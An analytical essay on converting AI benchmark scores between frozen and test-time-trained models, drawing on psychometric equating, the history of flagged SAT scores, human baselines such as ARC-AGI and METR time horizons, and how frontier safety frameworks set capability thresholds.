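*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) uses "linking" for any conversion of scores from one test to the scale of another. Equating, the strictest kind, corrects for accidental differences in difficulty between versions of an exam that were built to the same specification. After a successful equating, scores from the versions can be used interchangeably.

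Tests that differ more can still share a scale. American colleges use tables called concordances to compare scores on the SAT and the ACT, two competing admissions tests. A concordance matches scores so that an average score on one test corresponds to an average score on the other. Prediction instead aims for the best guess of a particular test-taker's score on the other test.

AI researchers already link scores from different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, though it doesn't make the benchmarks interchangeable.

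### From a frozen 50 to an adapted 63

To link frozen and adapted scores, an evaluator can test the same models under both conditions. This is hard to do well with people, who may be tired the second time or have learned from the first. With models, the evaluator can avoid this problem by restoring the original weights between runs. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that every model can also answer every item, which is rarely feasible with people.

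Let μ_X and σ_X be the mean and standard deviation of the group's frozen scores, and μ_Y and σ_Y those of its adapted scores. The linear link converts a frozen score x to

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Suppose the frozen scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the adapted scores average 55 with a standard deviation of 8. A frozen 50 is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to the adapted score one standard deviation above average:

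y = 55 + (8/10)(50 − 40) = 63

An adapted score of 63 converts back to a frozen score of 50. The implied gain varies with the frozen score. A frozen score of 30 converts to an adapted score of 47, a gain of 17 points, and a frozen score of 60 converts to 71, a gain of 11.

However, 63 isn't the best guess for a particular model with a frozen score of 50. Part of its lead over the average model may come from luck, or from strengths that matter less after adaptation, so its adapted score will probably be closer to the average. The prediction formula allows for this by multiplying the slope by ρ, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

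y = μ_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_X)(x − μ_X)

If ρ is 0.8, the prediction is 61.4. If the errors are also normally distributed, about 95% of models with a frozen score of 50 would have adapted scores between 52 and 71. Suppose model B comes from this population. Its converted score of 63 is higher than model A's adapted score of 58, but 58 is well within that range, so the conversion can't show which model is better.

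Predictions also don't work in reverse. Predicting the frozen score of a model with an adapted 63 gives 48, not 50.

Moses describes a proposed minimum correlation of 0.866 for concordances, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other. The equivalent figure for the linear link is 0.875.

Some updates probably meet this standard. The four models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on RULER averaged 69.2% as released and 72.7% with TTT-NTP, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.99. A linear link reproduces all four adapted scores to within 0.7 points. This is encouraging for small updates to similar models, although a line fitted to four points will usually match those same points closely.

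Wang and Heckel's results are much less regular. On MATH-500, TTRA narrowed the gap between the Llama base model and its fine-tuned version, and a line through the two models' adapted scores plotted against their frozen scores has a slope of only 0.12. On a test of medical diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%, which gives a slope of 0.92. Two models are far too few to estimate a relationship, but the difference between the slopes is a reason not to use a conversion from one benchmark on another.

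### What interchangeable scores require

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, examined when two tests can be equated. Moses gives an updated list of six requirements:

- **Same ability:** both tests measure the same thing.
- **Same conditions:** instructions, timing, aids and scoring are the same.
- **Reliability:** both scores are equally, and highly, free of chance error.
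- **Equity:** test-takers at any level of ability have no reason to prefer one test.
- **Symmetry:** converting a score and then converting it back returns the original.
- **Population invariance:** every subgroup of test-takers gives the same conversion.

Moses describes these requirements as ideals that real exams rarely meet in full, and some writers dispute individual ones. For example, *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. The linear link is symmetric by construction. Frozen and adapted runs fail the second requirement by definition because the update changes the conditions, so a conversion between them is a link and not an equating. The other four requirements determine how good that link can be.

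### Whether the update changes the ability measured

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the idea that a test works the same way in different groups or conditions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, applies it to AI developers: two models with equal ability should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever built them. For frozen and adapted runs, the condition is

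P(item i right | ability θ, frozen) = P(item i right | ability θ, adapted)

An update may raise a model's ability, θ, but a frozen and an adapted model with the same θ should have the same chance of answering each item correctly. If the items all depend on one ability, raising it should improve accuracy on every kind of question. The update in Akyürek and colleagues' BIG-Bench Hard experiment raised the average score but lowered accuracy on Boolean expressions, so it probably changed the mix of abilities as well as their level.

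Testing for invariance is difficult because the usual method first matches test-takers by ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that this matching is ill-defined when the same models take a benchmark in several languages, since the language affects their overall performance. Adaptation causes the same problem because it also affects overall performance.

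Even an invariant test doesn't give every group the same error rates at a pass mark. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that if one group has higher average ability than another and the same spread, the test correctly passes a larger share of that group's qualified members but correctly rejects a smaller share of its unqualified ones.

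### Reliability, equity and the ceiling

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from chance. On a 100-item test, the chance error in each score is about 5 points. In the example, the frozen scores have a reliability of 1 − 5²/10² = 0.75, and the adapted scores, which are closer together, have a reliability of 1 − 5²/8² = 0.61. Randomness in training would lower the reliability of the adapted scores further.

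If the errors in the two scores are independent, the correlation between the scores can't exceed √(0.75 × 0.61), or about 0.68, even if the update leaves the ability unchanged. That is well below the proposed minimum. With 1,000 items, the limit rises to 0.97. Running both conditions on the same items can raise the correlation because the scores then share some errors, but the link may be less accurate on new items.

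Equity fails when models with the same frozen score gain different amounts. Suppose two models both score 50 frozen, and the update would raise one to 55 and the other to 70. The conversion gives both 63. The developer of the first model would prefer to report the converted score, while the developer of the second would prefer to run the test. If developers can choose, the converted scores they report in place of test results will tend to be too high.

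The linear link is also unreliable near the ends of the scale. In the example, any frozen score above 96.25 converts to more than 100%, and a frozen zero converts to 23%. Equipercentile linking avoids impossible values by matching ranks. The frozen score that a tenth of the models exceed converts to the adapted score that a tenth exceed. But this method can't recover differences between models once they all score near the maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, where the two conditions were different harnesses and not weight updates, three models up to 31 points apart with the standard harness all scored within 2.5 points of the maximum with their adapters, so converting an adapter score back to a standard score would be close to guesswork.

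### Model families and small samples

Population invariance can fail even between well-designed exams. Moses reports that the concordance between combined ACT and SAT scores differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total. Similarly, if an update mainly improves mathematics or multiple-choice technique, the conversion between frozen and adapted scores could differ between model families with different training.

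Suppose half of the models in the example belong to one family and half to another. Both families have the same frozen scores, but the first averages 60 after adaptation and the second 50. For the combined standard deviation to be 8, each family's own must be about 6.2. A frozen 50 then converts to 66 in the first family and 56 in the second, while the combined link still gives 63. Dorans and Holland proposed summarising such discrepancies by their root mean square, which here is

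√[(3.2² + 6.8²)/2] ≈ 5.3 points

Real differences can be larger, as they were between the Qwen and Mistral models that Zuo and colleagues trained with TTRL.

Which items are easy can also depend on the model family. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) rescored models on the half of each benchmark's items where family made the least difference after adjusting for ability. Overall rankings barely changed. But in four of five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the closest pairs (models from different families within one point of each other) switched order, compared with 11% to 25% on random subsets of the same size. No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks, so a correction for family on one benchmark may not work on another.

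Any link between frozen and adapted scores is less precise when it is based on fewer models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the converted score is about 1.6 points for a frozen score of 50 and 3.4 points for a frozen score of 70, assuming normally distributed scores. These standard errors cover only uncertainty about the conversion line, not how far individual models fall above or below it. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, from Cambridge, simulated samples of 50 to 2,000 exam candidates. Zhang and colleagues' 61 models are just within that range, but most studies of test-time training use far fewer.

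The models in these studies are also unrepresentative, because researchers can only update weights they have access to. People often want to convert scores for a much stronger closed model, but applying a link from small open models to it requires extrapolating beyond the data.

### Flagged scores on the SAT

A similar problem has arisen in American admissions testing with students who need extra time because of a disability. Until 2003, the College Board, which owns the SAT, marked, or "flagged," these students' scores because a score earned with extra time might not mean the same as one earned under the standard limit. Under the profession's 1999 testing standards, a score should carry no flag when there was credible evidence of comparability. Without such evidence, people using the score should get specific information about the change in conditions, if the law permitted it.

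Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, a business-school admissions test, with extra time and a special computer. Education Week's *Special Education* (2002) reports that he sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in 1999 after business schools rejected him. ETS settled and stopped flagging GMAT scores. The College Board and Breimhorst's lawyers then jointly chose a panel to consider flagging on the SAT.

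The panel's majority report, *The Flagging Test Scores of Individuals with Disabilities* (Gregg, Mather and colleagues, 2002), recommended an end to flagging. Students with disabilities who first took the SAT under the standard limit and later with extra time gained 45 points in verbal and 38 in math. Other students who took it twice under the standard limit gained 13 and 12. The majority concluded that students with disabilities needed the extra time to show what they knew.

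That comparison doesn't show how much other students would gain from extra time, but the report cites a separate estimate of 5 to 10 points on the verbal section and 20 in mathematics. For the students with disabilities, subtracting the ordinary gain from a second attempt leaves 32 points on the verbal section and 26 in mathematics. Extra time therefore seems to have helped them much more than other students on the verbal section but only slightly more in mathematics, although the studies may not have allowed the same amount of time.

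The panel also considered whether extended-time scores predicted first-year college grades equally well. For men with learning disabilities, the predicted grades were too high by 0.21 on a standardised scale, while the error for women was only 0.02. Gregg and colleagues noted that the error was 0.22 for African-American men, whose scores were not flagged. In *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002) added high-school grades to the prediction. The error for men disappeared, but women did better in college than predicted.

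The majority acknowledged that researchers had not fully studied comparability and that the evidence was mixed. According to the Carolina Journal, the panel's two measurement experts answered "not sure" and "no" when asked whether the scores were comparable. A strict reading of the 1999 standards would then have favoured giving users some information about the conditions. The majority also argued on ethical grounds that a flag revealed a disability, discouraged students from requesting time they needed, and seemed to reduce their chances of admission. The College Board agreed in July 2002 to stop flagging scores, and the change took effect on 1 October 2003.

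Later evidence was mixed. Lindstrom (2006), in *The Role of Extended Time on the SAT Reasoning Test*, tested measurement invariance directly and found no real evidence that scores meant different things with and without extra time. Education Next's *Unflagged SATs* reported that in 2004 average scores under special conditions rose 8 points in verbal and 7 in mathematics, while those under standard conditions did not rise. More students without a real need may have requested extra time, but so may students whom the flag had deterred, and averages can't distinguish the two.

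### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Extra time and test-time training both raise scores by amounts that differ between test-takers, and whether either is justified depends on what the test is meant to measure. If reading speed isn't part of the ability being tested, extra time removes an obstacle to measuring that ability. If familiarity with a question format isn't part of the ability, an update that teaches only the format can make the score more accurate. An update that teaches the model to solve the problems is harder to defend on those grounds.

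The panel's main criticism of the prediction studies also applies to AI. Gregg and colleagues argued that a fair study would follow students who had extra time both on the SAT and in their college courses. Evaluators should likewise judge an adapted score by how well it predicts the work the model does with the same kind of update.

The reasons for removing the flag don't apply to AI models. Labeling a model's score "adapted" doesn't disclose anyone's disability or deter anyone from asking for help they are entitled to. Without those ethical objections, the 1999 standards' remaining advice is to describe the test conditions when comparability is in doubt.

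Extra time is also a much simpler change than test-time training. It doesn't change what the student knows, and it varies mainly in length. Test-time training changes the model itself, and its procedures differ so much that each would need its own link between frozen and adapted scores. An evaluator with access to the weights can usually avoid the conversion by running the missing test.

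## Human baselines when the model trains on each task

Evaluators who compare an adapted model with people rarely know how people would have scored after the kind of practice the model had. Finding out usually requires testing a second group of people.

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that most were too loosely designed or documented to support firm claims about people and models. Its checklist covers how researchers design a baseline, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and report them. For a model that trains on each task, the most important details are what people were given before the test and which people are counted in the final figure.

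### What people received in four studies

Even well-known studies test people under widely different conditions. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) tested people online on puzzles in the ARC format. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* describe sessions that ARC Prize ran in person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals to do software tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

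| Study | People | Preparation | Limits | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The ConceptARC Benchmark* | Online participants | Two very easy practice puzzles, with unlimited attempts | Three attempts per test grid | Accuracy, excluding inattentive participants |
| Chollet and colleagues | 407 members of the public | A tutorial on the interface | A 90-minute session | Share of attempts solved |
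| *ARC-AGI-3* | 486 members of the public | None for the games | One attempt per game, 30 minutes at most | Median number of actions among those who finished a level |
| METR | Professionals with about five years' experience | The same instructions as the AI | A request to work quickly | Average time of successful attempts |

None of these groups practised at length on variants of a task before attempting it, which is what some adapted models do.

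### Who counts in the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. It excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person finished each game, not that a typical person did. In the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the 14 players of another did.

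The reference for scoring models also leaves out the people who failed. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. Suppose ten people play a game with a single level, and four of them finish it in 40, 50, 60 and 80 actions. The reference is 60 actions. The three fastest players score 100%, the fourth scores (60/80)² = 56%, and the other six score zero. The ten people average 36%, even though 100% is meant to represent human performance.

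OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester in the real study scored 48%. A model that scored 48% would therefore match the average tester, although many readers would think it was half as good. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores. That is a fair criticism of the 100% label, but leaving out unsuccessful players also makes the target harder for models to reach.

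GPT-6 Astra passed this harder target. ARC Prize reports that, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Some of that advantage probably comes from the test conditions. A model can think for any length of time without losing points, whereas the testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned their bonus for finishing, regardless of how many actions they took. Pressing a key to see what happens is often the quickest way for a person to learn a game. The testers also had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep its earlier reasoning.

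But the testers had some practice that Astra lacked. They tried about nine games in a session, so by the last one they knew how such games usually work. ARC Prize could estimate how much this helped by comparing people who played a game early in their session with people who played the same game late.

### Average people and the best of a group

The ARC-AGI-2 study has the same gap between individual and group performance. Participants' 13,405 attempts at test grids had a 62% success rate. After ARC Prize removed puzzles that fewer than two people solved, the rate was 66%, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone viewed a puzzle for more than five seconds, so anyone who then skipped it lowered the human average.

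Each remaining puzzle was solved by at least two of the two to ten people who tried it, which is the basis for a human score of 100%. A group would get this score only if someone picked out its right answers. A comparable score for a model would count a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts was right. The 2026 contest winner scored 91.25%, above the average person's result and below the group's, but its team had prepared for ARC, while the human participants had only seen a tutorial.

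*H-ARC* (2024) measured both kinds of human score on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Attempts allowed | Average person | Puzzles solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Hu and colleagues' small vision network, trained only on ARC puzzles, scored 60.4% with test-time training, almost exactly the average human score with two attempts. Comparing it with the one-attempt human average instead would give the network a lead of nearly 13 points.

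### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had far more time for each problem than the human competitors. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of related variants and trains on them with reinforcement learning before it solves the original (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

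Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. Contestants work on three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, an average of an hour and a half per problem. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, about 48 times that average, and people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

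Training on variants isn't unfair in itself, because contestants prepare for years on old Olympiad problems, and trying a simpler version of a problem is a standard technique they can use during the exam. The main differences are the number of variants and the time spent. A proof is equally valid whether it took an hour or three days, so a mathematician who needs one can reasonably ignore the contest rules.

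The medal comparison is weaker evidence that the system matched a silver medallist's ability under exam conditions. To show that, DeepMind would have had to report what AlphaProof could solve in four and a half hours per session, with and without the updates. Later systems have largely overcome the time problem. In 2025 a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit, working from the problems in ordinary English.

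### Models and doctors on the same cases

Wang and Heckel tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a medical benchmark of clinical cases with a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports. They ran the test before and after TTRA, their method of preparing a model on the test's own questions. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as doctors on this benchmark, but only after TTRA.

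There is a good argument for using the adapted scores here, because doctors already know how to read a case and name a diagnosis. Google's small Gemma-3-1B, when frozen, did worse than random guessing among the four diagnoses. If the frozen models failed mainly because they didn't know how to answer, adapting them removed an obstacle that the doctors never faced.

But the models practised on the whole set of test cases, so besides learning how to answer, they may have picked up regularities in the cases, such as which findings tend to occur together. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has no equivalent opportunity. Repeating Wang and Heckel's mathematics check on these cases, with half held back for testing, would show whether the gains depend on having seen the test cases.

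The doctors' score came from an earlier study by Hager and colleagues, so other conditions may differ too. Wang and Heckel shortened long sections, such as imaging reports, with GPT-5 nano, which didn't exist when the doctors took the test. They also gave the models all the information at once. In practice, a doctor has to decide which examinations and tests to order, and the study doesn't cover the version of the benchmark that requires this. Its results apply to diagnosis from a complete file by models that have trained on those files.

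### METR's human-time unit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to a task's human time t. One way to write it is

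P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^b]

where H is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Training the model on each task would raise H but leave the human times unchanged. Suppose a frozen model has a two-hour horizon and b is 1. If training raises its success on two-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and improves the odds by the same factor on other tasks, the horizon becomes three hours. If b is 0.5, it becomes four and a half hours, so a 10-point gain in success rate can more than double the time horizon.

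*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an increase in horizon from two hours to three equals about two months of progress. Someone who added an adapted model to a chart of frozen models could therefore mistake the change in procedure for faster progress. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They are weaker on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

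The horizon doesn't depend on how long a model works, so counting the training time wouldn't fix the comparison, and an evaluator would have to report that time separately. The evaluator would also need to reset the weights between repeated runs of a task. METR runs each task six times, and a model that kept its updates could use what it learned in the first run during the other five.

Human task times, the unit of METR's time horizons, are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual professionals could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changes by less than 10%. The conditions people worked under also varied between tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let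 people use language models on one group of tasks, which would have shortened their times and lowered the horizons.

These errors matter less for measuring the effect of an update. If every human time is too short by the same factor, the frozen and adapted horizons are too short by that factor, so their ratio is still right. Errors that vary with task length can distort the ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An update that improves a weak model only slightly could produce a large jump in its horizon within the 2-to-30-minute range.

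The choice of people for the human baseline matters even more if a model trains on material about the task. METR's professionals are like new contractors who don't know the project, and METR says they probably take longer than an experienced employee would. Suppose a model trains on a company's code before each task and reaches a three-hour horizon, measured in contractors' time. If employees who know the code work three times as fast, the same horizon is one hour in their time. The employees are the better comparison for a manager deciding whether the adapted model could do their work.

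### How much people gain from practice

People also score higher when they retake a test. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests with a total of 134,436 participants. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Gains were larger when people received coaching or retook the identical test.

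Gains on the SAT are smaller. The students without disabilities in the flagging panel's report gained 12 or 13 points per section on their second attempt, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Briggs (2009), in *Preparation for College Admission Exams*, concluded that coaching adds about 10 to 20 points in mathematics and 5 to 10 in reading. However, most of these students were already familiar with multiple-choice exams, so practice may help more with an unfamiliar format such as ARC.

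In *H-ARC*, scores rose 12.4 points between one and two attempts because people got another chance at the same puzzle. The rise doesn't show that they had become better at new puzzles. To measure the effect of practice, researchers have to test people on puzzles they haven't seen.

Even a small practice effect can change a close comparison, such as the one between people and model A in the worked example. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would raise their average from 55% to about 59%.

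| | People without practice, 55% | People with practice, 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A frozen, 42% | People lead by 13 points | People lead by 17 points |
| Model A adapted, 58% | A leads by 3 points | People lead by 1 point |

Model A wins only when it has prepared and the people have not.

### Fairer designs

The most direct improvement is to test a second group of people after they have practised. *VISTA* (2026) cites results from a novice, who was new to the games, and an expert, who had studied the rules and practised the controls. It uses the novice as its reference for first-time play. The expert would be a better match for a model that trained beforehand, but one novice and one expert are far too few to estimate the effect of practice.

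A reliable estimate requires a fairly large study. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers need about 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the usual significance level. At ARC Prize's basic rate of $115 per session, testing 440 people would cost about $51,000, plus any separate practice sessions. That is expensive for a university group, but ARC Prize has already tested more than 440 people, and one of its runs of GPT-6 Astra cost nearly $50,000. Testing the same people before and after practice, on different but equally hard items, would require fewer participants.

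Researchers could also give people and models the same examples. For instance, a person and a model might each get the same ten solved puzzles and an hour to study them. The model could train on rotated copies of the puzzles, and the person could make notes or invent exercises. This design equalises the information each receives but not the computation, which has no obvious human equivalent. It is most useful for comparing how much people and models learn from the same material.

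Learning curves are more informative than any single comparison. Suppose people's scores rise from 55% to 59% after ten examples and then level off, while model A's rise from 42% to 58% after ten and to 64% after fifty. The model still trails people slightly after ten examples but leads after fifty, which a comparison at only one of those points would miss. Epoch AI's EBR-bench already records how people and models improve over repeated games.

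### The reply that people bring a lifetime of learning

Some people would object that humans always come to a test with some preparation. An adult who sees a grid puzzle for the first time has spent decades learning about objects, shapes and other people's intentions. On this view, extra training on each task only gives the model some of the preparation people already had, and withholding it would be unfair.

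That argument is strongest when the training teaches something that nearly every adult knows, such as how to answer in the requested format. It is weaker for a model that has already learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People and models both bring a great deal of earlier learning, but of different kinds, and nobody has a good way to compare them. A person's general experience also doesn't include hundreds of variants of the puzzle on the test.

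ARC Prize deals with this by restricting preparation for the test and ignoring differences in general background. It wants its official leaderboard to compare models with a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time, so it excludes systems built or trained specifically for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that only a player's first run counts, in order to measure learning and not memorisation. By the same reasoning, a general model that updated its weights from its own moves during a game should be allowed, since people learn from their moves too. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games should be compared with people who had done the same.

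An employer has less reason to care where an ability came from. If an adapted model will do a job that trained staff do now, the relevant human baseline is trained staff with their usual tools, and the comparison should include the cost of preparing both the staff and the model.

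## Capability thresholds set on frozen models

A wrong comparison with people produces a misleading claim, but a wrong comparison with a capability threshold can also leave a dangerous model without safeguards or put unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one. Whether an adapted score of 58% counts as crossing a 50% threshold depends on what the threshold represents and how the developer chose it.

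### The harmful ability and the test cut-off

A developer's policy sets a capability threshold by describing, in words, an ability that could lead to severe harm. Evaluators use test scores as evidence of whether a model has that ability.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A similar threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. The threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models whose help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm on a severe scale. None of these thresholds specifies a percentage score on a test.

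The descriptions also apply whether or not a model's weights stay fixed. A model that can help a novice only after an hour of extra training is just as dangerous in the hands of anyone who can run that training. The difficulty in applying the descriptions to adapted models lies in the test scores.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a given capability level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the results with other evidence and can ask for a closer study, such as testing by human experts or laboratory work. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which can combine test results with expert opinion and are meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

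Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024, it stopped relying on prespecified tests, arguing that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real level of concern requires.

The 50% in the worked example is therefore best understood as an indicative threshold. Under a policy like OpenAI's, a score of 58% would lead to further evaluation but wouldn't establish that the model had the capability. OpenAI followed this pattern with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold.

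Some descriptions do contain numbers, but the numbers refer to events outside a test. For AI research, Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. One of OpenAI's criteria is that, for several months, a generation of model improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Thresholds like these include any gains from updating weights, because they depend on the outcome rather than the model's score.

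### What the frameworks say about training and later improvements

Anthropic's current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published its current text, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's current text, version 2, dates from 15 April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing it.

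The European Union has a similar document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

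| Document | Fine-tuning and elicitation in tests | Improvements after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best available settings and tools, a version that rarely refuses, and fine-tuning if the weights will be released | New assessment if a change such as enabling fine-tuning makes the old report inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Appropriate" harnesses, computation and "other augmentations" | New assessment if a later version is materially more capable and this could undermine the case for its safety |
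| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule | A report on risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis of a significantly more capable public model |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, with fine-tuning among the listed methods | A safety margin for under-elicitation and later gains in capability |

None of the three companies' frameworks explicitly assumes that weights stay fixed. But the frameworks don't include the companies' test cut-offs, so an outsider can't check whether a cut-off was designed for a frozen model or one that trains during the test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail.

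OpenAI most clearly links its test conditions to how people will access the model. Its evaluators try to approximate everything an attacker could extract, and how much effort they make depends on the access they expect the attacker to have. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". An earlier version of its framework noted that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities".

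A frozen score in a safety test may come from different weights than the public model's, because OpenAI may need a differently trained variant to measure what a model could do without its refusals. A public benchmark score of 42% for the ordinary chatbot could therefore be lower than the frozen score that the safety team compares with its cut-off. Before considering test-time training, the evaluator should establish which starting model produced the 42%.

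Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a less specific version, required evaluators to consider the gains that a realistic attacker could get from fine-tuning, harnesses and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Anthropic also left a safety margin in case somebody stole the model or modified it through one of the company's fine-tuning products. The policy required a comprehensive assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

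The headroom was hard to quantify. The first version of the policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer. In the October 2024 entry of its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods such as taking the best of several answers. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and was relying on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

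Dropping the specific rules has advantages, since a rule written for the fine-tuning methods of 2023 could easily have missed test-time training, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check. Anthropic could satisfy its 2026 policy without studying adapted scores at all, as long as its argument about the risk was otherwise sound.

The frameworks also treat a changing model mainly as a series of separate versions. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability after a post-training run ends, but a product that learns from every conversation has no obvious end to its training. OpenAI's framework covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. According to a footnote, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. That is sensible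 for a single small change, but if a model goes through a thousand small changes, each may look too minor to test even though their combined effect is large.

### When a cut-off keeps its meaning

Suppose that a developer chose 50% because earlier models with that frozen score were about as helpful to novices as the threshold describes. The cut-off carries over to adapted models only if the same score still predicts the same real-world ability:

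P(harmful ability | score of 50%, frozen) = P(harmful ability | score of 50%, adapted)

A threshold set on frozen models can fail when it is applied to a model that trains during the test. One common reason is that training on test-like items can raise the model's score by more than it raises its ability. Many cybersecurity tests, for example, are puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a program. A model that trains on hundreds of them may learn which flaws the designers like to use and where they usually hide the text. This knowledge won't help it much in a real company's network, because nobody designed the network as a puzzle. Similarly, a model may get better at eliminating wrong options in a multiple-choice biology test without getting any better at explaining why a laboratory procedure failed.

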